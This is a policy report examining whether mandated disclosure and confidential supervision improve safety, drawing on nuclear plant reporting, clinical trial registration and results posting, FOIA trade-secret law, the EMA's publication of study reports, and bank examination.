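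Because the grades are secret, outsiders also cannot check whether they are accurate or whether a bad one leads to improvement. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had poor INPO evaluations for years, but its managers did too little about them. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives left early in 1988. INPO had seen the problem before the public did, but the decisive pressure came only after the NRC used its power to close the plant.

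Confidential grades are therefore easier to defend as an addition to public oversight than as a replacement for it. The NRC publishes event reports and most of its inspection findings, so people living near a plant have some evidence about its safety even though they cannot see INPO's grade. Without those publications, they would have to trust the operators to police themselves.

### Did reporting make reactors safer?

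US reactors have become more reliable since Three Mile Island. INPO counted about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year at the typical reactor in 1980 and fewer than one by about 2000. Hunter counted 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. An earlier ten-year review by the NRC found 138. The number of operating reactors has fallen by only about a tenth since 2012, so closures probably explain little of the difference.

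The recent record is less clear. Precursors showed no statistically significant trend between 2015 and 2024, except for a fall at one of the two main reactor types. Two events, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 percent of the decade's total estimated risk. From 2022 to 2024, sixteen precursors involved failed diesel generators, matching the highest three-year total on record. Analysts could see this pattern because operators had reported the individual failures.

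It is much harder to show that reporting caused the long-term improvement. After 1979, companies also improved training, bought control-room simulators, changed equipment and closed some troubled plants. The reporting rules applied to all plants at once, so researchers lack a comparison group, as they do for most securities rules. The number of precursors also depends partly on what operators report, so it could fall if they reported less, even if the plants stayed just as dangerous.

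*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), by the economist Catherine Hausman, studied how changes in plant ownership affected safety. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that earned market prices for their electricity. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman compared changes at the sold plants with changes at the others, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on most measures it improved.

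One likely reason is that many failures that threaten safety also stop a reactor from producing electricity, and the new owners bore the full cost of lost output. But both groups of plants had the same reporting duties and inspection system, so the study cannot show what reporting or inspection achieved. It also provides little evidence about accidents as rare as a core meltdown, since none occurred. It is better evidence that profit and safety can coincide under close supervision than that companies would be safe without that supervision.

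### Rewriting the rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The agency had proposed nearly all the new rules by September 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

Supporters of faster licensing argue that slow reviews have made reactors more expensive without making them safer. Hearings often took years. Under a rule that the NRC completed in October, they will run alongside the staff's technical review, and most should finish in about a year. The rule does not change the safety standards that applicants must meet (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026).

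Other changes reduce the number of people who check a company's safety case. In November the NRC announced that its outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on new designs and important safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman supports the change. Another new rule lets applicants rely more directly on the energy or war department's earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor (NRC). This avoids repeated work, but those departments also promote or buy the technology. Congress created the NRC in 1974 partly because the previous agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

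Edwin Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticised the industry's safety record. He argued in May 2025 that the order would destroy the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely. The following month Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Critics also object to a plan to drop the principle that companies should keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even when it is already below the legal limits. The Associated Press' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) describes the principle as a foundation of US radiation safety for 50 years.

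In September 2026 the NRC proposed revising its rules on suppliers' defects and non-emergency events, and cutting routine reporting and record-keeping (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The industry had asked the agency in 2018 to abolish all non-emergency telephone notices, partly because resident inspectors usually hear about such events anyway. NRC staff later favoured dropping only those that were unimportant to safety, needed no quick response or duplicated other records.

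Dropping some telephone calls would probably do little harm if written reports and resident inspectors remained. Cutting the written reports would be riskier, because the NRC has to read them all to find the roughly 15 percent that need detailed analysis.

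## Did registering drug trials make hidden results visible?

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must give its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. For a long time, however, doctors learned about drugs mainly from the trials that companies and researchers chose to publish in medical journals. Trials with favorable results are more likely to be published, a pattern researchers call publication bias. As a result, the FDA often knew about failed trials when the doctors prescribing a drug did not.

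### The antidepressant trials

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, and colleagues measured the bias for 12 antidepressants. They found 74 trials with 12,564 patients in the FDA's files and searched the journals for matching articles. Companies have to send the FDA their plans before they run these trials, so the files include the failures. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those reached a journal, as *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a later critique of the evidence for these drugs, recounts. The other 36 fared very differently:

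| | FDA judged the trial positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published in line with the FDA's view | 37 | 3 |
| Published as if positive | 0 | 11 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful. The FDA judged only about half of all 74 trials successful.

The 11 misleading articles show a second problem, outcome switching. Suppose a company plans to judge a drug by patients' depression scores after eight weeks and finds no benefit. If patients slept better, the article can open with that result and mention the depression scores much later or not at all.

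Both practices made the drugs look stronger. Researchers express a drug's benefit as an effect size:

effect size = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

The FDA's data gave an effect size of 0.31 and the journals' data gave 0.41, 32 percent higher. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, for example, the benefit would be about 2.5 points by the FDA's data and 3.3 by the journals'.

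The follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), covered 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. This time companies published all 15 positive trials. They accurately reported 7 of the other 15, or 47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. Six were never published. The last two had both failed, but the company combined them in one article and changed how it handled patients who dropped out, which produced a positive result. The published results exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs, and by almost nothing when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

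### Why the journals got results so quickly

Congress first required a public register of trials in 1997, but only for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases. The National Library of Medicine opened the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. The law did not require companies to post results. It also set no specific penalty for failing to register trials, and many companies did not comply.

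In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the leading medical journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. From 2005, researchers had to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. Turner and colleagues note that registrations rose by 73 percent in five months that year.

The condition worked partly because it applied before a trial started, when the company did not yet know the result. Registering takes little effort and keeps open the chance of an article in a leading journal, which helps persuade doctors to prescribe the drug. A company that skips registration cannot correct the omission later if the drug works, so it has a reason to register every trial, including those that will fail. University researchers have the same reason because their careers depend on publication.

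The rule was also easy to enforce. Researchers who wanted to publish came to the editors, who only had to ask for a registration number and did not have to search for unregistered trials.

When a registered trial has no published results, outsiders can see that they are missing. Before registration, outsiders could not tell a hidden bad result from a trial that never took place. Turner and colleagues list no registry number for eight of the 30 trials of the newer antidepressants, and those eight include all six unpublished trials. Companies published all of the other 22, though two appeared only in the misleading combined article. The unregistered trials may have been older, so changing attitudes could explain some of the difference in publication.

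Many journals were less strict than the editors' announcement suggested. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which pooled 19 studies, estimated that the registered share of published randomised trials rose from 25 percent in 2005 to 52 percent in 2015. The registration condition also did not require anyone to publish a failed trial.

### A deadline for results

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 added a requirement to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes them. For years companies and researchers disagreed about which trials the requirement covered. A detailed regulation, the Final Rule, settled most of these disagreements in 2017.

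| Rule | When to register | When to post results | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 law | No firm deadline at first | Not required | None specified |
| Journals' condition (2005) | Before the first patient joins | Not required | Member journals refuse the article |
| 2007 Act and 2017 Final Rule | Within 21 days after the first patient joins | Within a year of the primary completion date | Up to $10,000, then up to $10,000 a day |

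Results are due within a year of the primary completion date, the day researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. A company can ask for more time if the FDA has not yet approved the product. The law exempts phase 1 drug trials, which are the earliest, and small feasibility studies of medical devices. The results are summary tables, far shorter than the full clinical study reports that researchers spent years trying to obtain for the flu drug Tamiflu.

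The first results under the Final Rule were due in January 2018. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used software to apply the legal criteria to every entry in the register. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Of these, 1,722 (41 percent) had reported on time, 964 had reported late, and 1,523 had not reported. The share reporting on time had not improved since July 2018.

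Companies did better than universities. They had about three times the odds of meeting the deadline, after adjusting for differences such as the size of the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial). US government bodies did worst, with 31 percent of trials reported on time. However, once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely than other trials to stay unreported.

These figures differ sharply from those for drugs that reached the market. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the 2007 Act. Of the 101 trials that the Act did not cover, 64 percent were on the register and 10 percent had results posted there. All 41 trials that it covered were registered and had results posted. Researchers left 10 of the 29 unsuccessful earlier trials unpublished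 and reported 7 others misleadingly. They published all six unsuccessful later trials but reported one misleadingly.

Six trials are too few to prove much, but the contrast makes sense. A company seeking FDA approval has a strong reason to comply, and it has lawyers to keep track of its duties. A university researcher whose trial failed two years ago, or a small company that has abandoned a drug, has much less reason to finish the paperwork. The duty to report, unlike the duty to register, also falls due after the sponsor knows whether the results are welcome.

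Even for approved drugs, study results are often posted late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average.

### Why did heart trials stop succeeding?

If researchers used to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, making them name it in advance should reduce the number of reported successes. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. With the usual statistical test, each outcome has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a false benefit. Researchers who can pick the best outcome afterwards will therefore report a success about 22 percent of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

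Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for a fall in the share of trials showing a benefit among 55 large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all the later ones had.

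Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to call that the main outcome, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the fall. Tougher comparisons do not account for it, because about 60 percent of trials in both periods tested the drug against a placebo. Companies helped to pay for or supply most of the later trials, but that support would normally make positive findings more likely. However, approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer good drugs to test. Ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which left less room for a new drug to help.

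The type of outcome also changed. About half of the earlier trials measured an intermediate sign, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, but only four of the later ones did. Intermediate signs are usually easier to improve than the rate of heart attacks or deaths. This change cannot explain the whole fall in successes, because among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list that measured illness or death, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

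A bigger problem for the theory is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Their researchers could register before publication, but not before the trial began, and some may already have seen data by then. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of other changes, because every trial after 2000 was registered and no earlier trial was.

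### Researchers still switched outcomes

Registration makes outcome switching easy to detect, but somebody has to compare the article with the register. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over several months from October 2015. All five had endorsed standards that require authors to report planned outcomes and declare any changes.

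Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to send the journal a letter of correction. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the articles left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing this. Many of these changes were minor, and researchers sometimes have good reasons to change their plans, but readers need to know when they do. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

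Editors enforced the simple part of their policy, asking for a registration number, much better than the laborious part. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared leading journals' articles on large late-stage trials with the results posted on the registry. They found at least one discrepancy for 74 percent of the trials.

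### Hundreds of warnings and no fines

The FDA enforces the results deadline in stages, starting with a "pre-notice" that gives the sponsor 30 days to respond. If the FDA then finds a violation, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can seek the daily fine.

By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). In July 2026, the agency's own list still showed no fines (FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*). After Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to do more, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

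The $10,000-a-day penalty is also weaker than it looks, because it starts only if the sponsor ignores a formal notice for 30 days. Before that, the sponsor risks at most a single fine of about $10,000, adjusted for inflation. A sponsor can therefore wait and post the results only if it receives a notice.

One case shows how slowly enforcement can move. Duchesnay, a Canadian company, tested its morning-sickness drug Diclegis in pregnant adolescents. It entered results in the register's system as late as June 2022 but never completed the submission. The FDA sent it a pre-notice in March 2026 and a formal notice in October, when it also sent one to Addex Pharma, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

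The FDA's difficulty is partly legal, because to prove a violation its staff may have to search the files on each trial to establish that the law covers it. On 30 March 2026 it tried a less laborious approach, sending automated messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing results. The agency estimated that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had posted no results, but did not state which years the estimate covered.

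Till Bruckner, who founded the campaign group TranspariMED, expected the messages to bring out hundreds of missing results, because reminders from regulators had worked well in Europe (TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*). Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the petition, worried that they were "more symbolic than substantive". Reminders should help most where someone has forgotten or, like Duchesnay, left a submission unfinished. They will do little to sway a company that wants to hide a bad result and knows that the FDA has never fined anyone. European regulators have begun to enforce their own rules on publishing results (GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules*, 2026).

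Outsiders have done much of the monitoring. The Bennett Institute's website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, built at the University of Oxford, names the sponsor of every overdue trial and shows how many days late the results are. It also estimates the fines the government could have imposed, which had passed $5 billion by the time of Turner's follow-up. Such a list is possible only because the register is public and the deadline is a date that software can check. Nobody could build a similar list of material risks that companies have left out of their securities filings.

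It is less clear that the tracker changed what sponsors do. Compliance was flat during the tracker's first year and a half. The share of due trials with no results then fell from 36 percent in September 2019 to 21.5 percent in 2026, if the unnamed "independent tracking tool" that TranspariMED cites is this tracker, as it probably is. But some of that fall would have happened anyway, because many of the trials had several more years to report. The tracker also leaves out trials from 2007 to 2017 that a federal court brought under the reporting duty in February 2020, as *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes.

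### What companies said when the FDA refused a drug

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that explains why. For a long time the agency kept most of these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's announcement.

A 2015 study by FDA staff in the British Medical Journal tested how reliable those announcements were by comparing 61 letters with the companies' press releases (AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge?*). Companies had left out about 85 percent of the FDA's concerns about safety and effectiveness (MedPath's *FDA Publishes Over 200 Drug Rejection Letters in Historic Transparency Initiative*). Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the seven companies mentioned this.

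In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 rejection letters in one public database, all for drugs it had later approved. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that most of the letters had already been published with the approval documents. The larger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about drugs it had not approved and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. One lawyer questioned whether the agency's own disclosure regulations allow this (RAPS, *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*).

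Investors can now check a company's announcement against the FDA's redacted letter. The law firm Debevoise expects this to bring closer scrutiny of press releases and securities filings (*FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)*, 2026). If a company announced that the FDA had asked for changes at its factory but left out the agency's doubts about the drug's safety, investors might be able to sue over the half-truth, and the letter would help them prove it. The FDA has already written the letter, so publishing it takes little extra work and does not depend on the company's willingness to report bad news.

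## How can regulators and outside researchers see trade secrets without destroying their value?

The FDA now publishes its rejection letters, but it keeps most of the evidence behind them private. A company that wants approval for a drug sends the agency thousands of pages about its trials and manufacturing methods. Competitors who could read everything might copy work that took years. But if outsiders can't read any of it, they can't check whether the agency judged the drug correctly. Bank examiners accept this limitation and publish very little about individual banks.

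Secrecy can also help an agency learn more. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which privately grades reactors, voluntarily gave the NRC some of its safety reports, and a campaign group sued to see them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company volunteers and does not normally make public, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the law. Without that protection, the institute could have stopped sending the reports. The argument is weaker for mandated disclosure because companies must keep reporting, though they can still write as little as the law allows.

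### What counts as confidential in the United States

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and other confidential "commercial or financial information" that it obtains from a company. Courts have usually limited trade secrets here to valuable secrets about how a company makes its product. The process for making an airbag could qualify, for example, but not the way the airbag performs. Most disputes concern the broader category, confidential commercial information.

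From 1974, courts generally followed *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, under which an agency could treat information as confidential if releasing it would make such information harder to obtain in future or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it.

The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper investigating possible food stamp fraud had asked how much money each shop received from the programme. The Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, though the Court left open whether that promise is necessary. According to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Food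 Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), three justices would also have required "genuine harm" to the owner's business, objecting that the public should not lose access "whenever government and business wish it so".

A company can now prove much of its case by citing its own secrecy practices, such as marking documents confidential and making consultants sign secrecy agreements. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) criticises the Court for deferring too much to these practices. Attempts in Congress to restore the old test have failed.

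A separate change to the law may limit the damage. For requests made after June 2016, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The newspaper's request was older, so the Supreme Court did not consider this requirement. Lower courts have since disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects. A federal court in California decided that it is confidentiality itself, which means the requirement adds nothing, because every release ends confidentiality. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that reading and held that the agency must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests.

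Suppose a carmaker must send a safety agency its procedure for testing whether a battery catches fire in a crash. The company stores the procedure on a restricted server, and the agency has promised to keep it private. Reading it would save a competitor two weeks on a three-year project.

| Rule | What would justify withholding | Result for the test procedure |
|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* | Substantial competitive harm, or difficulty obtaining such information in future | Probably released, because two weeks is a small advantage and the company must submit the procedure anyway |
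| *Argus Leader* alone | The company keeps it private and the agency promised to do so | Withheld |
| *Argus Leader* and the 2016 law, as the California court reads it | Release would end its confidentiality | Withheld |
| *Argus Leader* and the 2016 law, as the Second Circuit reads it | Release would foreseeably cause some commercial harm | Probably withheld, because the harm need not be substantial |

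If the company had abandoned that type of battery and competitors could gain nothing from the procedure, the agency would have to release it under the Second Circuit's reading but could still keep it secret under the California court's.

### How little harm is enough

The Second Circuit's case concerned Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. The FDA approved it in September 2016, although its own reviewers had unanimously recommended against approval because of weaknesses in the company's trials. The two main trials had involved the same 12 patients. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, asked for the records that December.

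The FDA eventually released about 45,000 pages, some with redactions. According to the Department of Justice's *Seife v. FDA* (2020), the disputed redactions covered trial procedures, results, exploratory measures and "unrelated adverse events". An executive at the manufacturer, Sarepta, said competitors could use this material to design their own trials or predict the company's next moves. One of Seife's experts, a former FDA official, wrote that the results had a "small incremental value to competitors". The court took the expert's statement as further evidence of harm and ruled for the FDA. It added that the Act makes no exception when disclosure would serve public health.

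The court does not weigh the public benefit of disclosure, so a small commercial loss can block the release of records that would benefit the public greatly. The 2016 law does make agencies explain themselves more carefully. In a dispute over Tesla records held by the US road-safety regulator, a Tesla engineer sorted the documents into dozens of categories and linked each to a specific harm, and the court upheld the secrecy (Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT*, 2025). In August 2026 another court let the agriculture department withhold parts of documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to support a "climate-friendly" beef label, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026).

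Requesters have had some success with a different argument, that the information is not commercial. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the government had not shown that the names of companies supplying an execution drug were commercial information, even if the companies might lose business from the publicity. Another court ruled that customers' complaints about young people using Juul e-cigarettes were not commercial (Varadarajan). By this reasoning, a company could not keep a failed safety test secret merely because it was embarrassing, but it might still be able to withhold the technical details.

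Restoring the old competitive-harm test would probably not be enough to open the FDA's files. Even while that test applied, the FDA treated full trial reports as confidential with few exceptions (Doshi and Jefferson, 2016, *Open data 5 years on*). Officials also have a personal reason to be cautious, because the Trade Secrets Act makes some unauthorised disclosures a crime, while withholding too much usually risks only a lawsuit against the agency.

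An agency can avoid much of this dispute by telling companies, before it collects their information, that it will publish it. Courts have held that a company that submits information after such a warning loses its claim to confidentiality (Department of Justice).

### What the Tamiflu reports revealed

Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu in case of a pandemic. An influential analysis of its benefits combined ten industry-sponsored trials, but peer-reviewed journals had published only two of them, as *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on that analysis in 2006. When Cochrane's reviewers later tried to check it, the manufacturer, Roche, declined to provide the data, then supplied only selected files. The reviewers then warned that Cochrane's 2006 findings about complications might be unreliable.

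The reviewers wanted the clinical study reports, in which a company describes a trial's methods, planned analyses and results in far more detail than a journal article. They obtained about 3,200 pages from Roche. In January 2011 they also asked for reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union and had begun releasing such documents on request two months earlier. Within four months the EMA sent them 16 reports totaling 25,453 pages, without redactions.

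The clinical study reports revealed serious adverse events in trials whose published articles mentioned none (*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*). They also helped the reviewers count the relevant trials and learn what had happened in some that did not appear in journals until ten years after they ended.

Roche did not hand over its complete study reports on Tamiflu until 2013, about four years after Cochrane's reviewers first asked, and the argument about the drug continued afterward. Cochrane found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by less than a day in people treated for flu-like illness. A later analysis, which Roche helped to fund, found a benefit of about a day in people with laboratory-confirmed flu and none in those who turned out not to have flu (*Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*).

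Later requests to the EMA took longer than the first. Doshi and Jefferson, who had both worked on the Tamiflu review, tracked 12 of their requests between 2011 and 2015. The nine that the agency had finished took a median of 43 weeks, and one took 186. The EMA initially refused four requests but reversed three of those refusals on appeal. Ten of the 11 releases contained redactions, mostly of names and other identifying details, although some were so extensive that the researchers could not guess what was missing. They still considered eight of the 12 requests fully satisfied.

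Full study reports contain much more than public trial registries. Germany's agency for assessing medical treatments checked documents from 16 of its drug assessments for 12 basic items about each trial's methods and outcomes. The full study reports gave complete information on 90 percent of the items, compared with 51 percent for registry reports and 46 percent for journal articles (*Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*). The three sets of documents did not cover exactly the same trials, but the gap is large.

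A drug agency does not hold reports on every trial, however. For a review of anaemia drugs in cancer patients, the EMA supplied 52,287 pages on 17 trials, two of them unpublished. The researchers found 94 relevant trials, so they had to rely on other sources for most of them (*Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency reduce reporting biases?*).

### Publishing before anyone asks

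In October 2016 the EMA began publishing study reports without waiting for requests, under Policy 0070. A company that applies to sell a drug must prepare a version of its reports for publication. It can propose redacting commercially confidential passages, but it must justify each redaction, and the EMA decides whether to accept it. The company must also protect patients' identities.

In the first year, the EMA published 3,279 documents about 50 medicines, totaling more than 1.3 million pages. Companies proposed commercial redactions in 145 of the documents, and the agency accepted 24 percent of the proposed redactions (EMA). Only about 0.01 percent of the published pages contained commercial redactions, according to RAPS's *EMA report clinical data published on 50 medicine*.

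If companies had made the final decision, they might have hidden about four times as much. They may have asked to hide more than they expected to be allowed, but a company has little reason to limit what it hides when nobody can overrule it. California's SB 53 lets AI developers choose what to redact from the safety documents they publish.

Two drug companies challenged the EMA's release of documents on request. PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep a clinical study report secret, and MSD Animal Health wanted to protect toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. Both argued that the agency should presume that every part of such a report is confidential.

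In January 2020 the EU's highest court ruled against them. The EMA may use a general presumption of confidentiality, but it does not have to and can examine each document individually. A company that objects to disclosure must identify the passages and explain how releasing them would foreseeably harm its commercial interests. A general warning that someone might misuse the data is not enough (Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents*, 2020). The explanation must also reach the agency before it decides, so PTC could not rely on witness statements it submitted afterwards.

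US courts applying *Seife* also require a specific explanation of harm. The biggest difference is that the EMA chose to publish unless companies persuaded it not to, while the FDA chose to withhold and Seife had to sue.

The European policy still depended on the EMA having enough staff. The agency suspended Policy 0070 in December 2018, as it prepared to leave London because of Brexit. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines from 2020, but did not agree to restart the wider programme until December 2022 (Quigley, 2023, in *Policy 0070 relaunch*). Publication resumed for drugs with new active ingredients that the agency's committee assessed from September 2023 onward.

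The second stage began in May 2025, according to Instem's *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2*. It was due to cover all new applications, including refused and withdrawn ones, as well as major new uses of existing drugs, but not generics or close copies of biological medicines (Quigley, 2024, in *Clinical data publication*). The years without routine publication suggest that a legislature should make publication a legal duty and pay for the staff to do it.

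Since 2019, under Canadian regulations, most clinical information in a drug application has stopped being confidential business information once Health Canada, the national regulator, makes its final decision. Health Canada then publishes the documents, with patients' identities protected. Companies can still keep a few things confidential, such as test methods that only they use.

When secrecy has a fixed end, a company has privacy while its application is pending and knows in advance when that privacy will end. US trade secret protection under Exemption 4 has no time limit. In 2000 a federal court allowed the government to withhold technical drawings of an aircraft first built in 1935 (Department of Justice).

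### Did publication hurt companies?

Companies feared that competitors would copy their study reports and use them to win approval in countries with weaker rules (*Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU*). The fear is plausible, because a competitor would save a great deal of money by not running its own trials.

By early 2016 the EMA had released more than two million pages on request, mainly to people in industry, according to Doshi and Jefferson. Companies may have used these documents to copy a competitor's work, avoid repeating a failed trial, or learn what the agency expects. Copying could hurt the original company, but the other uses might mostly save money and spare patients from pointless trials.

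There is little public evidence that the releases caused serious commercial damage. PTC and MSD had a strong incentive to describe such damage precisely but did not do so in time. However, a company might never discover that a competitor had used its data, so some damage may have gone unnoticed. Researchers could test this by comparing later competition for drugs whose reports the EMA published with competition for similar drugs whose reports stayed private. The suspension of Policy 0070 might help, because it stopped publication for reasons unrelated to any particular drug.

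European rules also protect companies by letting outsiders read a document while limiting how competitors can use it. For several years after a drug's approval, a generic drug maker cannot rely on the original company's trial data to get its own copy approved. The EMA's website offers the published reports for non-commercial research. These limits are hard to enforce outside Europe.

The benefits of publication are easier to observe, though nobody has measured them well. In its first year, the website had 3,641 users, who downloaded documents 80,537 times (EMA). That is about 25 downloads per document, but these figures do not show how many people read the documents or found a mistake. For *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, reviewers contacted researchers who had already used study reports. All who replied said their analyses would have been impossible without the reports, and none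 had specific concerns about redaction. However, these researchers had all succeeded in using the reports, and most had obtained them before the policy began.

Researchers who obtain trial data through voluntary sharing schemes also rarely use the data to recheck a trial's main result, and more often explore new questions about the treatment or the disease (*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*). Publication makes independent checking possible, but an agency that wants a particular result checked may have to pay for the work.

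### Access for selected researchers

Some information is too sensitive to publish even with redactions. Patient records are one example, because a rare disease and a date of birth may be enough to identify someone. An agency can instead let approved researchers study the records on a secure system if they agree not to copy the records or use them commercially. The researchers can publish their conclusions but not the records. Christopher Morten, the law professor who petitioned the FDA over missing trial results, calls such arrangements "carefully bounded 'gardens' of information" (Varadarajan).

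This could resolve some disputes like Seife's. The FDA could have let independent statisticians examine the unredacted trial procedures and results without giving them to Sarepta's competitors. The public would have had a second opinion about a drug that the FDA's reviewers had advised rejecting.

A company that controls researchers' access to its data may turn away its likeliest critics or remove too much. Twelve drug companies set up a joint website where researchers could request trial data, and Roche offered password-protected access to its Tamiflu reports. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone* reanalyzed trials of two schizophrenia drugs, using patient-level data for nearly all of them, but three of the 35 accompanying study reports were missing pages from the main text or some of the outcome data.

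Doshi and Jefferson support such schemes but think the regulator itself should make available the data behind its decisions. The EMA does not ask people who request documents to give a reason. For material that might help someone cause harm, an AI regulator would have to check who the researchers were and what they planned to do. It could still decide whether to grant access itself instead of leaving that to the company, and let researchers appeal if they were refused.

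## Does confidential supervision of banks work better than publication?

US bank examiners can read almost any record a bank keeps, but they publish very little of what they find. Supporters of this secrecy think it makes bankers more open with examiners and lets examiners fix a weak bank without frightening its depositors. But if examiners are slow or too friendly, outsiders may not find out about a bank's problems until it fails.

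### How examiners work

Three federal agencies examine US banks, often alongside state regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises some state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises most other state-chartered banks.

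A small bank gets a full examination every 12 or 18 months. In September 2026, regulators estimated that a new housing law could let up to 188 more community banks use the 18-month cycle (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

Supervisors examine the largest banks more or less continuously. In 2014 the Fed had dedicated teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. Such teams receive some internal reports every day, meet managers and directors regularly, and can ask for almost any document. They also examine single subjects in depth, sometimes at several banks at once to compare them.

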